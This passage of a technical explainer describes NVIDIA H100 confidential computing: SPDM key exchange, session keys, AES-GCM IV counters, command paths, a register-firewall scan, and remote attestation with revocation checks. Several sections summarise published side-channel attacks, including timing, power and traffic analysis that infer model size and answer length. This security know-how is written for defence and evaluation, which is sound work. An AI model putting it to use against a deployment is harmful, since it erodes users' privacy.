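4. The GSP raises 8 to the power of 7 and divides by 17. The remainder is also 15.

The host sees 8 and 11 but not 10, 7 or 15. These numbers are small enough that it could find the secret by trying every possibility. No known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a useful time with realistically large numbers.

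Diffie-Hellman alone does not prove who is at the other end. A hostile host could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then read everything as it passed messages between them. SPDM therefore has the responder sign the exchange with a key whose certificate the requester can check. Each session also uses new secret numbers, so an attacker who later extracted a GPU's identity key, for example by fault injection, could impersonate that GPU but could not decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

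The exchange takes place early in the boot process. In the forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, a user who had read the driver's source code asked about the order and was told that the driver encrypts every later boot command, so almost everything depends on the session. Gu and colleagues also put the session before GSP-RM in one passage, but in another they say the key negotiation starts once GSP-RM is running. The driver's code makes it more likely that the session comes first.

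The keys last only as long as the driver stays loaded. The Linux driver normally releases the GPU's state when no program is using the GPU. In CC mode this would destroy the keys, and the GPU would need a reset before it could open a new session. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) therefore tells customers to turn on persistence mode, in which a small background program keeps the driver loaded.

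Anyone who controls the driver also has the session keys. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly, so the customer has to verify it as part of the CVM's software, using the CPU's attestation.

### The 44 session keys

The SPDM session gives both sides a master secret, from which they derive all their working keys. The usual method is to feed the master secret and a label, such as the name of the key, into a one-way function. Both sides get the same key from the same label, so they never have to send the key. Someone who steals one derived key cannot use it to compute the master secret or the other keys.

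The table gives the count for an H100, from the list that Gu and colleagues compiled.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands from the driver and replies from GSP-RM | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers through the GSP | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of GPU memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from user programs and kernel drivers | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase freed memory | 2 |
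| Copy engines | Data copied between the CVM and the GPU | 32 |
| Total | | 44 |

A copy engine moves data so that the compute engines, which run the customer's programs, do not have to. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers. Each has one key per direction for user mode (ordinary programs) and another pair for kernel mode (operating system drivers), for a total of 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys.

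SEC2 has an encryption key and a signing key for each mode. All of its keys protect messages sent to SEC2, because it can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. The two keys for memory-erasing commands are a recent addition. Earlier drivers signed these commands with SEC2's kernel-mode key, which suggests that they had only 42 keys in all. Gu and colleagues found that nothing uses the new encryption key yet.

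Separate keys limit the damage when one leaks. If a bug in a user program exposes a copy engine's user-mode keys, the attacker still cannot read or forge the kernel drivers' traffic, which includes changes to the GPU's page tables. Using a different key for each direction stops the host from sending the driver's own messages back to it as if they came from the GPU. Separate keys don't help if the attacker gets the master secret or takes over the kernel driver, which can derive every key.

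### AES-GCM and its counters

The H100 encrypts its traffic with AES-GCM. The cipher takes a 256-bit key and a 96-bit initialization vector (IV), a number that changes with every message. It uses them to produce a keystream, a series of bits that looks random. It then combines the keystream with the plaintext using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ, and calculates an authentication tag from the ciphertext. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ.

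Both ends have the same key, so either could have produced this tag. The GPU can use the tag to check that a message came from the CVM, but the tag can't prove this to anyone else. It is therefore not a digital signature, although Nertney and Mandakolathur call it one.

The IV does not have to be secret, but the sender must never reuse an IV with the same key. This example with four-bit messages shows why.

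| | Message 1 | Message 2 | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 1010 | 0011 | 1001 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 | 0000 |
| Ciphertext | 1100 | 0101 | 1001 |

The host can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the identical keystreams and learn exactly where the plaintexts differ, without having the key. If it knows one plaintext, such as the weights of a public model, it can calculate the other. Reusing an IV also leaks information about the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which can let an attacker forge messages.

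The CVM and the GPU avoid this by agreeing on a starting IV and each adding one after every transfer (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024, *PipeLLM*). They never send the IV itself, and each direction has its own counter.

The counters also prevent replay attacks. Suppose the CVM sends messages A, B and C with IVs 5, 6 and 7, and the GPU has accepted A and now expects IV 6.

| What the host does next | IV used to encrypt | IV the GPU uses | Result |
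|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers B | 6 | 6 | The tags match |
| Delivers A again | 5 | 6 | The tags differ |
| Drops B and delivers C | 7 | 6 | The tags differ |

The GPU therefore notices repeated, missing and reordered messages. The host can still cause errors in this way, but that only denies service.

PipeLLM, a system built by Tan and colleagues, depends on these counters. It saves time by encrypting data before a program requests it, so it must predict which IV will be current at the time of the transfer. If the predicted IV is too high, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy transfers until the counter catches up; if it is too low, PipeLLM must discard the ciphertext. The system worked on a real H100, which is good evidence that the GPU enforces the IV order.

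PipeLLM also keeps speculatively encrypted data in the CVM's private memory until it confirms that the prediction was correct. After a wrong prediction, it reuses the IV for a different message, so a host that saw both ciphertexts could compare them as in the four-bit example.

A 96-bit IV has about 8 × 10^28 possible values, enough for a billion messages a second for 2.5 trillion years. The real limit may be lower. According to Gu and colleagues, all channels (queues through which programs or drivers send work to the GPU) on the same copy engine share its keys but keep separate counters. The counters must not overlap, so part of the IV probably identifies the channel, which leaves fewer bits for counting. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software can replace the encryption key automatically and users can change the default policy for this.

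### Following a batch of weights to the GPU

To load a model's weights onto the GPU, the program serving the model in the CVM uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Part of CUDA's driver is closed-source, so outsiders know the path the weights take less well than the key exchange. Tan and colleagues intercepted the driver's calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Gu and colleagues did the same and inferred much of the rest. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together and was told that NVIDIA does not document them further.

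These accounts and NVIDIA's own agree on the main steps:

1. The program asks CUDA to copy a batch of weights to the GPU.
2. CUDA reads the weights from the CVM's private memory. The CPU removes its own memory encryption as it does so.
3. CUDA encrypts the weights with a copy engine's key and the current IV, and writes the ciphertext and tag to the bounce buffer. The host can read or change the buffer's contents but does not have the key.
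4. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe using direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read memory without the CPU's help.
5. The copy engine verifies the tag and decrypts the weights into the CPR. If the tag is wrong, the transfer fails.
6. Both ends add one to their counters for this direction.

A large copy consists of many small ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 17,505 decryption calls during a copy of 8.25 gibibytes from a Blackwell B200 to the CVM. Each call handled about 517 kilobytes on average, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If an H100 uses pieces of the same size for copies from the CVM to the GPU, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights would cross in about 27,000 pieces, each with its own IV and tag.

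Asad and Grunseid also found that the GPU does not use the Linux kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer, which handled only the CVM's disk and network traffic. NVIDIA's driver manages its own buffers because the GPU's traffic must be encrypted with the session keys, and the kernel's buffer copies data without encrypting it.

The model's answer takes the reverse route. It starts as plaintext in the CPR. A copy engine encrypts it with the key and counter for that direction, then writes the ciphertext and tag to the bounce buffer. CUDA checks the tag and decrypts the answer into the CVM's private memory. The GPU can also encrypt the signal it sends the CVM when a job finishes, so that the host cannot fake it. The serving program then encrypts the answer again before sending it over the network to the customer.

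### Getting the first command to the GPU safely

A copy engine needs commands that specify what to fetch and decrypt. Normally, the driver writes these commands to memory it shares with the GPU, but in CC mode a hostile host could rewrite them there. Encrypting the commands would not be enough, because the GPU would first need a trustworthy command to decrypt them.

Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA solves this in its Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) driver, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. The driver first sends SEC2 a set of signed commands, which do not need encryption because they contain no secrets. After SEC2 verifies the signatures, the commands set up 16 launch channels inside the CPR. Each launch channel permanently holds a short sequence that fetches and decrypts whatever comes next.

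After that, the driver can send each new task in encrypted form:

1. The driver encrypts the task's commands, along with instructions for launching them, and puts both in the bounce buffer.
2. The permanent sequence in a launch channel decrypts the launch instructions into the CPR.
3. The launch instructions decrypt the task's commands and start them on another copy engine.
4. A second channel, paired with the first, moves it back to its permanent sequence, ready for the next task.

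The permanent sequence stays in the CPR, so the host cannot change it. However, some pointers and signals associated with SEC2 remain unprotected in shared memory.

The customer's own GPU programs start through CUDA instead. Gu and colleagues expect that path to work similarly, and they saw CUDA's driver collect keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines. But they could not see how the driver uses these keys to launch a program, so they rated the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. This gap is significant because most AI workloads rely on that path.

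### What can cross the edge of the CPR

Most of the GPU's memory belongs to the CPR. A small area outside it holds encrypted command buffers and data on its way between GPUs, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud.

The compute engines cannot read or write outside the CPR, and an attempt causes a memory fault. Even a faulty or malicious GPU program therefore cannot write plaintext weights where the host could read them directly. NVIDIA based this rule on an older feature for protecting films, in which an engine that reads decoded video frames cannot write outside the protected memory.

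The copy engines can cross the boundary, but the hardware controls what happens to the data.

| From | To | What the copy engine does |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | CPR | Can copy the plaintext as it is |
| CPR | Outside the CPR | Encrypts the data and adds a tag |
| Outside the CPR | CPR | Verifies and decrypts the data |
| Outside the CPR | Outside the CPR | Can copy the data as it is |

The host normally reaches a GPU through PCIe address windows, which are ranges of addresses that map to the GPU's memory or to its control registers. These registers hold settings and status information. In CC mode, a firewall blocks access to the CPR through these windows and hides most of the registers.

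CC mode also restricts the GPU's management and debugging interfaces. The server's management controller can normally update firmware and read performance data, but in CC mode it can read only general information about the card's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The JTAG port, which engineers use to debug chips, is disabled. These restrictions depend on the firmware being correct, and the VBIOS flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in September 2025 involved unsafe debugging access.

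The performance counters are also off, and some timing tools do not work properly. Asad and Grunseid report that CUDA's usual function for timing GPU work can return negative values in CC mode, and that NVIDIA's profiler turns off its GPU tracing. They describe both as deliberate measures against side channels. NVIDIA's operations guide calls the timing function inaccurate but gives no reason. Asad and Grunseid could still use another timer on the GPU, so these restrictions would not stop a program inside the CVM from timing its own work.

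### Scanning the control registers

Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by acting as a hostile host. The H100's control registers occupy a 16-megabyte address window called BAR0. The researchers read the whole window twice, once with CC mode off and once with it on. Each pass took 4,194,304 reads of 4 bytes.

| Response | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
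| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

About 333,000 reads returned a value with CC mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on. The zeros also hide the layout of the window, because the host can no longer tell a protected register from an address with no register behind it.

The danger from the remaining 1,042 fields is harder to judge because NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do. The host needs some registers to manage the card, for example to reset it, and many of the fields may hold nothing sensitive. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields are for and why the host needs them.

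The scan also tested only reads. A register that returns zero might still accept writes, and changing a setting could do more harm than reading it. Cards with newer firmware may also expose a different number of fields.

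## What a hostile host can still observe or change

The session keys stop the host from reading data in transit between the CVM and the GPU. But the host can still see when messages pass and how long they are, and it can alter anything in shared memory that the driver neither encrypts nor signs. Gu and colleagues, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, looked for such gaps in six paths between a CVM and an H100. They presented the results at MLSys, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, after an early version called *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). In their slides, they conclude that the design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

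### How the researchers tested the six paths

The team used an H100 SXM5, the version for NVIDIA's multi-GPU server boards, with the Linux hypervisor KVM. Inside the CVM, they added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record messages before encryption. For the command queues, they also dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what a hostile host would see.

The table separates what the team found exposed from what an attacker might do with it. The exposures are well supported because the logs and the driver's code show which data sits in shared memory. The possible uses are mostly inferred, as the team did not report carrying out an attack.

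| Path | Exposed to the host | Possible use | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Message headers and queue positions | Guess command types; repeat, skip or reorder commands | Encrypt the headers and positions |
| GSP memory transfers | Longer times for large transfers | Estimate transfer sizes | Constant timing or random noise |
| GPU memory faults | A pointer that advances with each fault | Count faults | None, as the risk is low |
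| Unified Virtual Memory | SEC2's queue, write pointer and completion signals | Redirect SEC2 to other commands | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory scrubbing | Erase commands and completion signals | Watch memory being freed; forge a signal | Stronger protection, not specified |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown | Encrypt all sensitive data |

### Commands to the GSP

The driver controls the GPU largely through remote procedure calls, which are requests for another processor to run a function and return the result. The commands and replies pass through two queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues extracted a list of 1,588 command types and their codes from NVIDIA's development kit, then used it to label the calls in their logs.

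The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number and the number of queue slots the command fills. The queues' read and write positions are also in plaintext, as is a table of 129 addresses that shows where everything is. The first entry is the table's own address, which makes the table easier to find in a large virtual machine.

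The memory dump confirmed that a host can read all of this, so it can follow the driver's activity call by call. A message that fills several slots stands out, and the researchers say the host can infer its type "with high accuracy", though they give no figure.

How much damage a host could do by changing the queue positions is less clear. The researchers warn that this could make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands. But if this path counts its messages the way the copy engines do, a command that arrives out of order would fail its tag check, and the host would achieve only a denial of service.

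### GSP memory transfers and faults

In CC mode, the driver cannot write directly to protected GPU memory, so it sends the GSP a request to copy the data. Researchers logged all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) during the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time went to handling the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer.

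A host that timed the requests might therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, but probably not a 16-byte transfer from a 200-byte one. The researchers recorded the times inside the CVM and did not show that a host could recover the sizes. This path is separate from the copy engines, which carry bulk data such as model weights.

To trigger memory faults, the researchers wrote a CUDA program that accessed invalid addresses. The GSP encrypts each fault record and places it in shared memory, where the driver collects it. The host cannot read the records, but it can count them by reading a pointer through the BAR0 register window. The researchers consider the risk low because faults are rare. Faults may be more frequent in programs that use Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), because a GPU fault can also trigger the move of a page into GPU memory.

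### UVM and memory scrubbing

The UVM driver uses SEC2 to set up the launch channels that later carry the driver's encrypted commands. SEC2 finds its own commands through a queue in shared memory, and the driver does not encrypt or sign the queue's entries. A host could change an entry to point SEC2 at the host's commands, but SEC2 checks each command's signature and should reject them. The researchers did not report testing this attack or trying to replay an old set of commands with a valid signature.

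SEC2 also erases GPU memory that a program has freed. The driver signs the erase commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can see when a program frees memory. The host can probably also see how much, because each command has to specify the area to erase.

SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies, so the signal that an erasure has finished is unprotected. A host that forged this signal might make the driver reuse memory that still held old data. That memory would go to another program in the same CVM, since the GPU erases everything at reset before the next customer uses it. The host would not get the data, but the exposure could matter to a company that runs programs for several clients in one CVM.

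### The closed CUDA path

CUDA's driver is closed-source, so researchers could only list the five kinds of data it has to protect: customer data, GPU programs, their arguments, their launch settings and the command queues. The encryption calls they intercepted are good evidence that CUDA protects large copies.

The launch settings for each GPU program include the number of threads and the memory it needs, so a long series of them could reveal much about a model's architecture. There is no evidence that CUDA sends these settings in plaintext, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

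### NVIDIA's response

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA does not appear to have replied publicly. It has since given the erase commands their own keys, but the commands and completion signals remain readable. The release notes for driver 590 show that Hopper and Blackwell still transfer data through bounce buffers, so most of the other exposures probably remain.

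NVIDIA may not consider all of them flaws. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe countermeasures to side channels through management access, debugging ports and performance counters, but do not mention the size or timing of encrypted traffic.

### What transfer sizes could reveal

AES-GCM produces ciphertext of the same length as the plaintext, so encryption alone does not hide the size of a transfer. A host that counts 27,000 full pieces of 517 kilobytes as a model loads can work out that the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits 7 billion 16-bit weights or 14 billion 8-bit weights. If the customer is using a public model, this considerably narrows down which one it could be.

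The host might also estimate the length of an answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and according to Asad and Grunseid, the encrypted transfers from the GPU include the results of token selection. If the serving program reads back each token separately, the host could count these transfers. This would be harder on a busy server, where one transfer may contain tokens for many users.

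No published study appears to have tested either idea on an H100 in CC mode. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says that several side channels specific to language models in TEEs have not been studied systematically. The closest evidence comes from GPUs without CC mode or from studies that do not establish that it was on.

### Timing attacks on other GPUs

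Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, tested whether one tenant could spy on another who was using a different GPU in the same server. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's main memory. These reads slowed slightly when the victim's GPU wrote to memory through the same memory controller, so the attacker could tell how long the victim's model spent on each answer.

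When the attacker could separate the requests, the estimated and true output lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99. In tests on three larger models, the attacker could separate them for only six of nine victim processes.

The attacker could sometimes also tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. Balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50 percent) reached 95.5 percent on a small Qwen model. On a larger Qwen model, it was 65 and 82 percent in two runs, and the third run failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused.

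The attack needs a steady flow of data from the victim's GPU to main memory, which can happen when a model is too large for the GPU. It did no better than guessing against a production setup of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The researchers did not test CC mode, but they found no signal from transfers through bounce buffers, so the attack may not work on a confidential H100. A hostile host would have little use for it anyway, because the host can watch the bounce buffer directly.

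Other attacks target GPUs that several tenants share through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature that divides one GPU into partitions. *PAGE404* (2026) used the GH200, which combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU and moves memory pages between them in hardware. An attacker in one partition used the timing of these moves to estimate how many tokens a small Google model had processed in another, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attacker had to know which model was running, and the model had to handle one request at a time.

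*Behind Bars* (Cheng Gu, Levine and colleagues) describes a side-channel attack on the cache partitions that MIG is supposed to keep separate. It notes that NVIDIA's documentation presents MIG as a foundation of its confidential computing. The attack does not apply to the rented H100, where one CVM has the whole GPU, but it would matter if several customers shared a confidential GPU.

### Power readings and network traffic

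A GPU's power use changes with its workload. *Energon* (2025) inferred the architecture of transformers from power and temperature readings, which another tenant on a partitioned GPU collected with NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring tools. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that a program confined to a small partition of an A100 could read the power use of the whole GPU. In its main experiment, an observer without administrator rights took a reading every 20 milliseconds. The A100 does not have Hopper's CC mode.

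A confidential H100 still gives health information to the server's management controller, but NVIDIA's white paper does not specify whether this includes power and temperature. The administrator could also measure power with a meter on the server's power supply, although the server's other components would make the reading less precise.

Network traffic is easier to observe, because the host carries every packet to and from the CVM. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) ran models on a server with two H100s and captured the encrypted traffic between the models and users. The timing of the response packets varied with the model and the category of the prompt. CC mode would not prevent this, because the pattern appears in the network packets, after the answer has left the GPU.

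### What the administrator of the rented H100 gains

None of these findings gives the administrator the model's weights or the text that passes through the GPU. The administrator can most realistically learn when the service is busy, roughly how large the model is and how long its answers are. If users connect directly to the CVM, the administrator can also match this information to their network addresses. For a medical or legal service, knowing that a particular person received a long answer, or probably a refusal, at a particular time could breach that person's privacy.

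The administrator probably cannot corrupt the model's answers. The exposed pointers and signals might let them disrupt the GPU's work, but nobody has shown that they can change a calculation without the CVM detecting it. This conclusion is less certain because the CUDA path is closed.

Prompt text is at greater risk on the CPU. The CVM tokenizes each prompt before sending it to the GPU. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed prompts from the memory accesses made during tokenization in an Intel TDX virtual machine. *OTRO* (2026) proposes a tokenizer that hides its memory access pattern.

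The company can make the metadata less useful by padding answers to a few standard lengths and sending them at regular intervals instead of token by token. Users would wait longer for the first words, and the padding would use extra bandwidth. These measures would hide less from an administrator who also watches the bounce buffer, unless the serving program makes its GPU transfers equally regular.

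## How a remote user verifies the GPU

Encryption and firewalls protect a customer only if the CVM is connected to a genuine H100 with acceptable firmware and CC mode on. The customer checks this remotely with a program called a verifier, which requests a signed report of the GPU's state from the GPU and compares the report with data NVIDIA publishes.

### The procedure step by step

Gu and colleagues followed the process on an H100 by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's verification software and driver. With some details from NVIDIA's documentation, it works like this:

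1. The verifier generates a random nonce and passes it to the GPU through the driver. NVIDIA's software requires a nonce of 32 bytes.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with its attestation key. Each record holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
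3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver.
4. It replaces the root certificate in that chain with its own copy, then checks that each certificate correctly vouches for the next.
5. It asks NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
6. It checks the report's signature and compares the nonce with the one it sent.
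7. It downloads two Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version, and checks their signatures and certificates too.
8. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the manifests allow.

The verifier that Gu and colleagues describe checks the certificates before it requests the report, whereas NVIDIA's online service receives both together. The order doesn't matter as long as every check succeeds before the customer relies on the GPU.

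The five certificates lead from NVIDIA's root key to a key for the GPU model, then to the key that NVIDIA uses to provision individual GPUs, then to the device identity key and finally to the attestation key. The verifier needs its own copy of the root certificate because an attacker who controlled the driver could supply an invented chain, including its root, in which every signature is valid. That chain would fail when checked against NVIDIA's real root.

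The manifests are public, and an IETF wiki page shows how to list them. They have names such as NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001, where the last part encodes VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01, the original minimum for confidential computing on the H100. The driver and VBIOS manifests cover different records, and verification fails if both contain an active value for the same record.

### How the firmware affects the attestation key

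At each full reset, the GPU derives its attestation key and certifies it with the permanent identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, the derivation mixes a secret from the fuses with measurements of specific firmware:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Nertney describes this process as deterministic, so a GPU with unchanged firmware gets the same attestation key after every reset. The verifier therefore has to rely on the nonce, rather than a valid signature, to know that a report is recent.

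The GPU derives the key that signs the report from a measurement of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key. An attacker might get altered firmware past the signature check, perhaps with a glitch, and have it write the genuine version's hash into the report. The altered firmware would still have to sign the report with the key derived from its own measurement. That key's certificate contains a firmware identifier (FWID), and the verifier would reject the false hash because it doesn't match the FWID. Reporting the true hash would also fail, because that hash isn't in NVIDIA's manifest.

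NVIDIA has not published exactly what the H100's FWID covers. On BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network processor, the first FWID is a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The equivalent firmware on the H100 would be GSP-FMC. If the H100 works the same way, the measurement of GSP-RM depends on GSP-FMC recording it correctly.

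This method also assumes that altered firmware cannot read the fused secret or use the identity key freely. An attacker with the identity key could create a new attestation key and certify it with any FWID.

Public accounts conflict on which processor handles attestation. An NVIDIA engineer wrote that the GSP signs the messages, but NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as having exclusive access to the identity key. Gu and colleagues found that the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, which supports the engineer's account.

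### A passing report and a failing one

Suppose a verifier sends the same nonce to two H100s with the same driver and VBIOS versions. The table shows three of the 64 records. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Item | Expected | GPU A | GPU B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Valid, not revoked | Valid, not revoked | Valid, not revoked |
| Report signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
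| Nonce | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| VBIOS | 4c19 | 4c19 | 4c19 |
| Firmware loaded by the driver | e07b | e07b | e07b |
| Fuse settings | 12d5 or 90ae | 90ae | 5b30 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

GPU B is a genuine NVIDIA product, and its report is authentic and recent. GPU B fails verification because the hash of its fuse settings matches neither allowed value. The verifier can identify which record is wrong but not what changed, since a hash does not reveal its input.

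A hostile host has few ways to hide this. If it changes 5b30 to 90ae, the signature becomes invalid. If it replays a report that GPU B produced before the change, the nonce will not match. The host could also forward the nonce to GPU A and present GPU A's report as GPU B's. This is a relay attack, and it needs a separate defence.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes mismatches to incorrect settings, altered hardware or software, or malicious activity. It tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if the mismatch remains. Another NVIDIA guide says CC-DevTools mode can also cause a mismatch, so a host that chooses this mode should not be able to pass the GPU off as fully protected.

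### Old firmware, manifests on hold and repaired memory

Some results depend on the customer's policy, the rules for deciding which GPUs to accept. The most important case is a genuine GPU with outdated firmware. The verifier chooses manifests by the version numbers in the report, so it compares an old VBIOS with the manifest for that version. Every measurement matches, and the GPU passes unless NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate or the customer has a rule against that version.

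A customer who accepts every version that NVIDIA has not revoked depends on NVIDIA to revoke flawed versions quickly. They would be unwise to assume, for example, that NVIDIA has revoked every manifest for the firmware affected by CVE-2025-23301, the VBIOS debugging flaw. The customer can instead accept only listed versions, as in a sample policy from Intel (2026) that requires an exact hardware model, driver version and VBIOS version. This is safer, but the customer's service stops whenever an honest host installs an update that is not yet on the list. Those interruptions are probably worth accepting to protect a valuable AI model.

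NVIDIA marks manifests for pre-release drivers as on hold, according to *Releases*, the change log for its online verification service. The service used to pass GPUs with these drivers, but since December 2024 it has failed them unless the customer opts in with a special header in the request.

A developer testing a new driver may want to opt in, but a customer with real secrets should refuse, because opting in would also mean accepting a released version that NVIDIA had put on hold over a suspected flaw. Developers who need pre-release drivers should therefore have a separate policy that never gives them access to production secrets.

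A harmless repair can also make a genuine GPU fail attestation. NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, attestation then fails because drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change. NVIDIA recommends updating the driver, which is better than ignoring the mismatch because ignoring it might also hide a dangerous change to something else covered by the same record.

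If NVIDIA has revoked a manifest, the customer should switch to another driver or VBIOS version. If it has revoked one of the GPU's own certificates, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software recommends replacing the device or software.

### Local verification, NRAS and Intel Trust Authority

The customer can run the verifier in the CVM, send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or use Intel Trust Authority, which checks the CPU and GPU together.

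| | Local verifier | NRAS | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the GPU's measurements | The customer's software | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, by default |
| Who receives the full GPU report | The customer | NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Whether it also checks the CVM | No | No | Yes, with Intel TDX |
| Who must be trusted, besides the chip makers' signing keys | Whoever controls the verifier's software | NVIDIA's online service | Both companies' online services |
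| Whether it works offline | Only with stored manifests and revocation data | No | No |

These services receive hashes, certificates and version numbers, and don't need the model or users' prompts. But the certificates identify an individual GPU, and NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS states that NVIDIA collects this identity along with IP addresses. NVIDIA could therefore learn which customer is using which GPU and when.

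Local verification reduces this exposure but does not remove it. The local verifier still uses NVIDIA's online manifest and OCSP services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. An OCSP request includes the certificate's serial number, so a request about a GPU's device identity certificate identifies that GPU.

A local result is also unreliable if a hostile host has replaced the verifier in the CVM, because the replacement could approve any GPU. The customer therefore has to either check the CVM through the CPU's attestation first or send the GPU's evidence to a verifier on a machine they control.

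NVIDIA says NRAS runs in a secure, attested enclave. One NRAS error code mentions a "Nitro" document, which suggests that it uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Using NRAS adds a service that could fail or make mistakes, but it doesn't add a new company to trust, since NVIDIA already makes the GPU and signs its manifests. Nertney also describes a step where NRAS can apply a policy to known mismatches before issuing its result, so a pass might include an exception that NVIDIA allowed.

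NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the security of remote verification "highest" and local verification "high", without explaining the difference. NVIDIA can keep its own service up to date more reliably than many customers can keep a local verifier up to date. But a local verifier in a properly attested CVM could be the better choice for a customer who wants to depend less on NVIDIA's servers.

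Intel Trust Authority checks the TDX evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and puts both results into one signed token. The GPU result therefore comes from NRAS, without an independent check by Intel. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier that avoids the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status.

In Intel's sample token for the combined CPU and GPU check, both GPUs pass, but the status of the CPU's security components is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. A customer who checked only NVIDIA's overall result would miss this. Intel recommends the combined check over checking the GPU alone, because the GPU depends on the CVM. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA employees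 on a common format for such results on Azure.

### What happens when revocation data is old

Revocation matters especially for the GPU's own certificates because they may never expire. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, while the manifests' certificates expire in 2027. If someone steals a GPU's identity key, NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate, and every verifier has to check for the revocation.

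An OCSP response is valid for a limited time. The example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* runs from 05:56 on one day to 05:56 on the next. If a verifier stores that response and NVIDIA revokes the certificate at 07:00 on the first day, the verifier may keep accepting the certificate for almost 23 hours. An isolated site that updates its data once a week could miss a revocation for a week or more, and it would have to accept expired responses.

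A hostile host can interfere with the OCSP revocation check because it carries the CVM's network traffic. It cannot forge a signed response, but it can block the request, which hides a revocation if the verifier treats a missing response as approval. It could also replay an old "good" response until that response expires. To prevent replay, the verifier can include a nonce in each OCSP request and check that the response contains it.

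NVIDIA's sample command for querying the service turns off both the nonce and the check of the response's signature. That may be convenient for a demonstration, but it makes the command unsuitable for a real verifier.

Manifests are easier to store because each one describes a fixed version and its signature reveals any alteration. The customer still needs recent information about whether NVIDIA has revoked the manifest. For isolated sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and OCSP data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* does not specify how often Trust Outpost has to update them.

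The customer has to decide how old the verification data may be and what to do when an update fails. In one of NVIDIA's reference designs, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the system to "fail closed" (refuse to continue) when the data has expired. This lets the host stop the service by blocking the network, but the host can already stop it by switching off the server.

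### Reading the result token

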